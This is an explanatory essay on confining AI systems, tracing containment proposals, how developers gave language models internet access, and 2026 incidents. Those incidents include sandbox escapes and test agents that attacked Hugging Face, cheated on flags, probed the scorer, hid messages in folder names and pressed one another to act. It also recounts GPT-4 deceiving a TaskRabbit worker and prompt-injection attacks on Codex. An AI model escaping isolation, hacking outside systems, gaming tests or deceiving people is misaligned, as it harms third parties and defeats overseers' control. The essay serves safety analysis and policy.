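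He also tested how often difficult cases occur by chance. Only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that tried to save time by not running the program up to the full time limit gave the wrong verdict on the program written against it. A superintelligence looking for a way out would presumably write such programs, so the random sample is not very reassuring. Refusing doubtful programs is much better protection because it does not depend on difficult cases being rare.

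Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which means proving that programs behave as intended. They rejected it because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a reasonable argument about usefulness, but it does not show that confinement is impossible. The researchers also pointed out that people use phones every day without proof that the software is safe, but they doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

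More seriously, the proof treats harming people as an instruction that a program either carries out or does not. A verifier can prove that a program never writes to a certain file because programmers can define this exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. The cancer recipe is not a program, and proving that the software that printed it followed every rule would reveal nothing about the recipe's effect on patients.

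*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the argument to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a program that runs code. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but the general problem is still PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The paper also shows that approving a list of safe tools achieves little if one of them can run any program the agent writes.

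### Engineering requirements for a container

A verifier, a scoring system or a locked door is useful only if the confined machine cannot tamper with it. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worked on the more practical problem of preventing such tampering. They wanted researchers to be able to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, before knowing what it could do or what it was trying to do. The container has to be ready before any testing starts, because even the tests that would show whether testing is safe may be unsafe.

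A system can cause trouble without being hostile. For a system trained to get the highest score in a video game, exploiting a bug is as good as playing well, and the system might go on to interfere with the software around the game. Babcock and colleagues drew up six requirements for a container.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Block unintended inputs and outputs | Developers know everything the system can communicate with |
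| Protect logs and debugging information | Researchers see what the system actually computed, not what it would like them to see |
| Provide reliable automatic checks | The container can stop the system if something goes wrong, and the system cannot remove the checks |
| Make tests repeatable | Researchers can run a strange result again with closer monitoring |
| Allow a secure reset | Nothing from one test remains in the hardware for the next |
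| Isolate tests from one another | Systems on the same equipment cannot exchange information |

An air gap helps with only the first of these. It does not stop a system from falsifying its own test results or leaving something behind in the hardware, and developers may create connections themselves to get around a technical problem. Ordinary security software was also inadequate. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that in the previous two years researchers had found critical flaws in every major sandboxing product they examined.

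They therefore recommended several layers of different kinds, with alarms that shut the system down if it breaks through a layer. The alarms matter as much as the layers, because without them the system would keep trying until it got out. If a system could eventually get through any layer but had a 30% chance of setting off an alarm at each one, its chance of getting through four layers unnoticed would be about 24%, assuming the alarms work independently. A system that could study the alarms would have a better chance, so the container should hide how they work.

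Bostrom's tripwires are alarms of this sort, and the guidelines divide them into two types. Technical tripwires react to something any program might do, such as changing its own code, while semantic tripwires react to the content of the system's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew how a future system would represent its plans. They also warned that developers might ignore or disable an alarm that seemed to go off for no reason.

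The guidelines also treat information going into the box as a risk. Books on psychology or computer security, personal details about the researchers and manuals for the container could all help a system get out. Researchers can withhold much of this, but a system meant to learn what people value has to learn about people, and that knowledge would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues did not resolve this conflict, and expected such projects to need stronger safeguards of other kinds.

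Only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory can select and train them carefully. They would still face very clever persuasion, and a message might reach somebody who did not know that plugging in a particular cable was dangerous. Babcock and colleagues observed that nobody had yet studied countermeasures to the persuasion used in AI-box games, or how a machine might get people to open a container by accident.

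*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of this work, objected that the language of containment was too underdeveloped to use in practice. The objection seems fair for terms such as "semantic tripwire", but less so for protected logs and secure resets, which engineers could start building with existing tools. No available software met all six requirements in 2016, though Babcock and colleagues believed that existing techniques combined with a few new components could meet them.

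They were less confident that developers would accept the burden. They expected responsible teams in a competitive field to accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude, but thought that anyone who adopted the strictest measures would fall behind. They also worried that if a container was secure but awkward to use, a researcher who ran into one of its limits might disable an essential protection to get on with the work.

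## How developers connected language models to the internet, 2021 to 2025

Babcock and colleagues were designing containers for machines that nobody had built. The question of how much confinement developers would accept became practical with language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model can produce only text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email unless somebody writes another program to carry out the instructions in its text. Developers therefore had to build each connection to the outside deliberately, and they usually explained why when they announced it.

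### WebGPT's ten commands

In December 2021, OpenAI described an early example of a language model connected to the internet in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. The model had ten commands, which let it search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, move around a page, quote passages and stop. After each command, it received a new summary of the question and its progress, and it had no other memory of earlier steps.

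In 56% of comparisons, people preferred the best model's answer to one written by a human using the same browser. The quotations made answers easier to judge, because checking whether a passage supports a claim takes less work than researching the claim from scratch. The early confinement proposals treated a connection to the outside as a danger, but here the connection also helped people check the model's answers. This benefit was limited because training rewarded the model for picking whatever sources its judges would find convincing.

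WebGPT's browser used the live web during training as well as afterwards, and Nakano and colleagues considered how this could go wrong. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. It could learn this without being taught, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and doing it once by chance could be enough. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because its browser could not fill in forms and the model was far too weak to find a way around that.

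WebGPT was quite tightly confined, although even "input-only access" to the internet counts as a way out under Yudkowsky's protocol. It could follow only existing links and could not write its own web addresses. On a page with 64 links, its choice could convey at most six bits of information to the site's owner. Its search queries could convey much more, but they went to Bing.

Nakano and colleagues knew the literature on confinement, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the risks from much more capable models and a science fiction novel for the idea that such a system could extend its own access. They argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence that web access is safe, "even at train time", and suggested tripwires to catch bad behaviour early. They justified connecting WebGPT to the internet largely by its limited capabilities, so OpenAI would need a new argument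 for a stronger model.

### ChatGPT and the new Bing

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without web access. Reuters' *Microsoft packs Bing search engine, Edge browser with AI* reported in February 2023 that its answers were limited to data as of 2021. ChatGPT resembled an oracle, but anybody could talk to it and act on its advice. OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, treats out-of-date information as one of the limitations that a connection would fix. OpenAI did not present the missing connection as a precaution.

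Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, opened a limited preview of a new Bing on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT's launch. Its chatbot searched the web and summarised what it found. Microsoft said the model behind it was more powerful than ChatGPT, and Microsoft (2023) later named GPT-4 among the technologies Bing ran on. The public could therefore use a stronger OpenAI model with web results while ChatGPT still had no web access.

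The chatbot could plan a holiday and provide booking links, but the user had to make the booking. Microsoft named safeguards covering misinformation, harmful content and data safety, and said it needed feedback from real use to improve the models.

On the same day, Microsoft held a call for investors, the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), in which finance executive Phil Ockenden said that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's advertising business then brought in nearly $18 billion a year, so one point would increase its revenue by about 11%. An analyst worried about the cost of answering each query, which he estimated at a couple of cents. Chief financial officer Amy Hood replied that new users would still be profitable.

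Live search was central to this plan. Ockenden said that combining OpenAI's newest models with Bing's real-time information would create "a product that's really special". A chatbot with no information from after 2021 could hardly compete with Google on news, prices or the weather. At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today" (NPR, 2023).

OpenAI worried that such a race could lower safety standards. In the system card within its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's risks, it gave this as one reason it had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It had also asked people with good forecasting records how to reduce the pressure, and their suggestions included waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly. By the time OpenAI published this in March, its partner Microsoft had been offering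 GPT-4 through Bing for about five weeks.

Microsoft soon limited Bing Chat to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had also proposed short sessions for oracle AIs, but to protect the operators from manipulation, whereas Microsoft's stated reason was that very long chats could confuse the model. The five-exchange limit lasted from Friday to Tuesday. Microsoft then allowed six exchanges per session and 60 per day, Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

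### Testing whether GPT-4 could survive on its own

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust without human help.

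In the best-known part of the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle.

The exchange is much weaker evidence of an independent escape than it seems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on ARC's fuller account, notes that a human suggested and helped with some of the model's actions. The exchange is still a good example of the weakness in any box with people outside it, because the worker had not promised to refuse anything and had no reason to think the favour mattered.

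ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But it had not trained them for the task, and the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that ARC would have to train the final version further and test it before anybody could judge these abilities reliably. OpenAI released the model without waiting for those tests. The decision was defensible if the early versions failed by a wide margin, but it did not fully meet the standard that Nakano and colleagues had proposed.

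Another tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. In Bostrom's terms, a system that both designs and orders a drug is a genie rather than an oracle.

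These tests also reversed the order that Babcock and colleagues had recommended, which was to have a secure container in place before any testing. Testers can't find out whether a sealed-off model is able to hire a stranger or rent a server unless they simulate the stranger and the server. ARC could accept some contact with the outside because it was testing a fairly weak model, but testing a much stronger one this way could itself be dangerous.

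### Plugins and programs built by outsiders

On 23 March 2023, less than two weeks after a final round of internal testing on GPT-4, OpenAI began adding tools called plugins to ChatGPT. It started with a small group of users and developers from a waiting list. The first outside plugins came from twelve companies, including the travel agent Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, the messaging company Slack, and Zapier, which links other companies' software together. OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch, and that plugins might, for example, book flights or order food.

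OpenAI supplied two plugins of its own and restricted both. The first was a web browser that could only send GET requests, which retrieve pages from a server. It could not submit forms, so it could not edit Wikipedia or buy anything. OpenAI said this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. The second plugin ran programs that ChatGPT wrote, in a sandbox with temporary storage and no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that the lack of internet access made the sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

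The sandbox confined the code, but the model could also affect the world through other companies' plugins. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The testers had also used the plugins for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. Most of the early debate concerned an AI with dangerous aims of its own, but prompt injection can make a model without such aims follow the instructions of a hostile person who has written a web page.

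Other developers could connect models to the internet without waiting for OpenAI's plugins. Once a company sells access to a model through an API, a service that lets other programs send the model text and receive replies, customers can write programs that act on those replies. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released at the end of March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user and let it search the web and save files. ARC had already shown how simple such a loop could be. The company selling access can monitor what passes through its API and cut off customers, but an offline sandbox on its own servers does not restrict a loop running on someone else's computer.

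### Anthropic lets a model use a mouse

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how the model looks at screenshots, works out how many pixels to move the cursor, then clicks or types. Claude could in principle use any program a person could, including filling in forms in a web browser, while WebGPT had only the ten commands OpenAI designed for it.

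Claude was still bad at using a computer. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, about twice the next-best model's 7.7% but far below the 70 to 75% typical of people. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. During another, it stopped working on a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

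Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during this training, for safety reasons, and taught it with a few simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor. In this it was stricter than OpenAI had been with the much weaker WebGPT. At release, Anthropic left most of the confinement to its customers. Willison (2024), a programmer's weblog, quoted its advice to run the model in a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, and to limit its access to sensitive data and websites. Anthropic also recommended keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks. In its standard instructions, reproduced in *Computer use (beta)*, Anthropic told Claude that it had a "sandboxed computing environment", but customers had to make sure this was true.

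Anthropic argued that it was better to release the feature early and learn about problems than to give computer access for the first time to a much more dangerous model later. Its own rules placed Claude at AI Safety Level 2, below the levels that call for stronger safeguards against catastrophic risks. Chalmers had advised people to watch an AI in a sealed world and connect it once they trusted it, but Anthropic wanted to learn from the connection itself while mistakes would do less harm.

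This is a sensible way to discover problems such as prompt injection, which depend on real websites and attackers. But it works best if the developer is willing to disconnect later models when the evidence is unfavorable. By then, customers may have built their businesses on the access, and competitors may offer it too. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating its safety measures, but in the announcement it did not name any result that would make it withdraw the feature.

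### Codex goes online after 18 days

OpenAI released Codex, an agent that writes and tests software, on 16 May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own container, a sandbox on OpenAI's servers loaded with the customer's code. The container could use the internet while it installed the software the task required. OpenAI disabled the connection before the model started work. The model could edit files and run commands but could not reach any website. When it finished, the customer could review its changes, along with a record of its actions, before accepting them.

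OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) listed four risks particular to Codex: users might ask it to do something harmful, it might make mistakes, it might claim to have finished work that it had not done, or an attacker might inject instructions. Codex worked offline, which guarded against all of these except false claims. A connected agent could, for example, delete a remote database by accident, flood a website with requests, or send a customer's private code to an attacker.

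OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore injected instructions, and it did so in 98% of tests. That is poor protection on its own, because if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With the network disconnected, a successful attacker could still damage the code in the container but could not send it anywhere.

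On 3 June 2025, OpenAI let customers give its coding agent, Codex, access to the internet. Chief executive Sam Altman said that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI's documentation, *Agent internet access*, gives an example of what could go wrong. A customer asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report contains a command that sends part of the customer's work to an attacker's server, and Codex runs it.

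Customers could reduce this risk by limiting Codex to chosen websites and to requests that fetch data. OpenAI supplied a list of about 70 sites that programmers commonly use. The list includes GitHub, so Codex could still read the malicious report, but it could not send the stolen data to the server in the example, which is not on the list. The limit would be less effective against an attacker who received the data through a site on the list, since several of them let anybody publish.

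When Codex's internet access setting disappeared from some users' accounts in late June, they complained in *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One called the setting "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions". A few complaints can't show what most customers wanted, but they illustrate how quickly people can come to expect a new connection.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could click through websites, fill in forms and run code on a virtual computer. OpenAI had barred its 2023 browser plugin from submitting forms. The agent asked the user's permission before consequential steps such as purchases. By September, Codex could also use the network from customers' own computers, and OpenAI warned that this exposed it to more text that might contain hidden instructions.

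### How long the restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Start | First relaxation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no web access | 30 November 2022 | 23 March 2023, for a small group | 113 |
| Bing chats stop after five exchanges | 17 February 2023 | 21 February 2023, six exchanges | 4 |
| Codex works offline | 16 May 2025 | 3 June 2025, at the customer's choice | 18 |

The 113 days are a poor measure of OpenAI's caution. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had known for almost a year how to connect a model to a browser, but it still had to build a service that could handle many users and other companies' software. The figure for Bing is also a poor measure, because the change was small and Microsoft had never presented the limit as a way to confine the model.

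Codex is a clearer case, because OpenAI described the dangers of internet access on the day it launched the offline version. Eighteen days later, it let customers turn on internet access, with a warning and some controls, but it did not say that the dangers had gone away. Internet access was still off by default in 2026.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

Developers also need to protect a model from theft. Training produces a huge set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Developers can limit which employees have access, encrypt the files and watch for intruders, but these measures do little to stop a model from doing harm through a browser that its developer has given it.

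A limit on outgoing data could make it very slow to steal a model's weights through a text terminal, but it would barely hinder the leak of a password or a harmful recipe. WebGPT's largest version had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 350 gigabytes, or 2.8 trillion bits. Sending them through the terminal as text would take about 175 million pages of 2,000 characters. A 16-character password needs only 128 bits, and a harmful recipe might fit on one page.

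The two problems overlap if a model can copy its own weights to another computer, which researchers call self-exfiltration. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported tests of some of the skills this would require, such as setting up a different language model on a rented server. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but none of the full tasks in 100 trials. The result was reassuring about GPT-4o, but the trials did not test confinement, since a model that lacks the skill to leave would fail however weak its confinement was.

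### Oracles and gatekeepers in commercial products

None of these announcements describes an oracle of the kind that Armstrong and his colleagues designed. ChatGPT answered questions, but OpenAI did not hide any answers, restrict replies to a checked list, or withhold information about people from the model. It had trained the model on text from the internet, then used people's ratings of its answers to improve them. ChatGPT, which anyone could open in a browser, was even less like Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's sealed room.

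Commercial sandboxes shared many features with the older proposals. Codex had a separate container for each task, a record of its actions and, at first, no internet connection while the model was in control, all similar to what Babcock and colleagues had asked for. OpenAI justified these measures mainly by the danger of accidents, misuse and outside attackers, but they would also obstruct a model with bad intentions. They might obstruct such a model for less time than a careless program, because the model would search for weaknesses in them.

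The customer was the closest thing to a gatekeeper. OpenAI's guide to Codex's security describes an approval policy that determines when the agent must ask for approval before leaving its sandbox, using the network or running an unfamiliar command. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers only had to refuse, while a Codex customer has other work to do and needs no training to approve a request. The customer also usually has a good reason to approve, because the agent may be unable to finish the job otherwise.

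## Confinement attempted, breached and demanded again in 2026

Codex customers decide what an agent can reach after OpenAI releases it. Anthropic took a different precaution in April 2026 by restricting who could use its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Limiting who can use a model and sandboxing it protect against different dangers. A short list of customers keeps a powerful tool away from criminals, but each approved customer can still connect the model to a network. It also doesn't restrict the developer's own staff, who run the model before any customer does. A sandbox restricts what the model can reach, however many people use it. This matters most during testing, when the developer knows least about the model's behavior.

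Mythos got online during testing, when limiting which customers could use it would not have helped. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in early April Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, received an email from a Mythos model saying that it was browsing the internet, although Anthropic had meant its test environment to be offline. The email was harmless, and it showed Anthropic that the sandbox had failed. The breach would be less alarming if the testers had asked the model to look for a way out, but a sandbox should hold in that case too.

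### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious breach came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before releasing its models, OpenAI measures how well they can attack software so that it can choose safeguards. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would make it hard to measure the models' abilities.

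OpenAI intended its agents to have no internet access and most of them to work alone, according to its technical report of August 2026. Each run had its own sandbox, and OpenAI controlled its network access separately. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet and stored them. The agents found flaws in this service, some previously unknown, and used it to exchange messages and get online.

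METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some press accounts attribute the attack to all the agents on the board. For example, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes a swarm of more than 1,200 agents that compromised Hugging Face's servers.

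Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the incident affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

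Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, accounted for a smaller share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents kept going: the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

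Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had also read online that the test checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

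Some early comments suggested a broader motive. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing group Palisade Research, said in July that the model seemed to have escaped before it had any plan for using the internet. He thought models would predictably seek freedom because it helps them pursue their goals. OpenAI's later timeline begins on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had mistakenly made the task impossible by blocking internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

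The agents sometimes recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked password to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against solving its task. Ladish was right that the models could tell what OpenAI wanted and acted against it anyway.

### Alarms that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

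| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, after agents had overloaded the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
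| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and began a wider investigation |

The agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, 54 days before the last of these alerts. The alarm on 27 June worked, and the responders correctly traced it to the test. The staff knew why it had gone off and still let the run continue. Stopping it would have meant losing some test results. Babcock and colleagues had worried about a different case, in which developers would ignore an alarm that seemed to go off for no reason. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

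The repairs of early July show that fixing only the known flaws helps little. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back online through a different flaw. The repair had also erased the message board, so the agents built a new one using folder names, which carried messages in much the same way as Lampson's file locks.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's last alert. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads for that family of research models, but it found one more copy on 29 July.

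### Tests that were connected by mistake

Other developers then looked through their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where programmers download Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned of the breach from Anthropic.

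Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This low rate is not very reassuring, because a developer that runs tests on this scale should expect several breaches, while one that ran only a few hundred would probably never see any.

OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. As OpenAI (2026) described it in August, Irregular told the model that it had no internet access and asked it to attack a fictional target in a simulated network. The target's name matched a real website, and a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. A model that makes this mistake has no reason to hold back, so the case strongly suggests careless testing but is only weak evidence that the model would defy its operators.

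In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company because of a similar testing error. Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment as OpenAI's, so some of these breaches may share a cause, and counting them separately could overstate how many testers made the mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In tests that began on 25 July, it recorded 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. The agents registered accounts with real companies, for instance, and used a password that someone else's agent had left in public. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on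 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

### How isolation failed

In two further cases, a model got past working restrictions. Infocom reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, bypassed the limits of a test sandbox and copied answers from GitHub. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network filtering and contacted another company's chatbot. The gap was a configuration error, which makes this case partly similar to those at Irregular and Anthropic. But OpenAI had isolated the model from the rest of the internet, and the model had to find the one place where the isolation failed.

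| How isolation failed | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The model overcame it | Mythos email; OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face; Kimi K3; OpenAI's September training run | 4 |
| Testers never put it in place, through misconfiguration | Anthropic's three breaches; OpenAI's model at Irregular; Muse Spark | 5 |
| The model persuaded a person to release it | None | 0 |

The table counts the Hugging Face incident as one case, although it involved hundreds of agents and several routes to the internet. It leaves out the UK institute's tests because they did not use isolation. It also omits some incidents whose causes are unclear. Developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that a model had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Press reports also name Google among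 the developers with such incidents but do not describe what happened.

The real numbers are probably higher. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these notices may concern minor events or different parts of the same event, so they cannot simply be added to the table.

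The first two rows require different precautions. A tester can use a checklist and a network test before each run to find and close a connection left open by mistake. Containing a model that discovers unknown flaws requires better software, more layers of protection and quick detection. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at a security company, draws the same distinction and adds that telling a model it is inside a simulation does not make up for a network that leads outside.

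The zero in the last row is weak evidence that gatekeepers can resist persuasion, because these agents were working on automated tasks and generally had nobody to ask for release. The staff member who let the June run continue helped the agents, but no agent had argued for that decision. Persuasion did occur between agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gave this as an example of how agents that trust one another's goals can be manipulated.

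### The pauses

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI paused work on its research computers in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In August, it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also took these measures because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its risk rules.

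OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Automated systems were to examine a model's actions and raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert was about a serious violation, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false or pause the work. Under this rule, the responders who traced the June alert to ExploitGym would almost certainly have had to pause the run.

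In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had also stopped external hacking tests and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring flagged a model's escape within 15 minutes in September. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

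During this pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

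By October, OpenAI's safety cases included a containment test. Before deciding whether to proceed with training, OpenAI would use a large amount of computing to have its strongest models attack the training environment. This is a better basis for the decision than a description of the defences, since the package service had also looked adequate on paper. But the training is meant to produce a stronger model than the ones used in the test, so an environment that withstands their attacks could still fail to contain the new model.

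### Training without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the rule that the responsible approach is "to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". OpenAI based this on the current state of monitoring, internet security and alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Almost five years earlier, it had trained WebGPT on the live web because the model seemed too weak to do any harm.

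OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" from saved and indexed web pages, so that models that will browse the web for customers can practise searching and using applications without touching a real site. This is roughly the sort of sealed environment Chalmers proposed, except that it is full of information about people, which he wanted to keep out.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for some tests with a connection. OpenAI will keep the cutoff until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not explain how good they would have to be. A developer under commercial pressure could decide that almost any improvement is enough.

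Anthropic doubted that the approach would work well. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports the company's view that complex web research is hard to reproduce faithfully offline, and that isolating training computers would be difficult and expensive. The first objection seems strongest for tasks that require a site to respond to the model. A model can practise finding a museum's opening hours on a saved page, but it needs a working copy of the booking system to practise booking a ticket. Developers can build such copies for common tasks, though probably not for the whole web.

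Anthropic had nevertheless begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company had taken a similar step in 2024, when it kept Claude offline while teaching it to use a computer.

### What OpenAI's own attackers found

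During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. It had already cut back connections to the outside but had kept some for services that handled measurements, logs and identity checks. The agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network rules and reported its findings to the makers of the affected software.

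In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents had found no way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This is weaker than a claim that they found no route, since there could be one that is hard to use or that sets off an alarm. The claim is still useful if the monitors work and somebody acts on their alerts, but OpenAI had recently had trouble with both.

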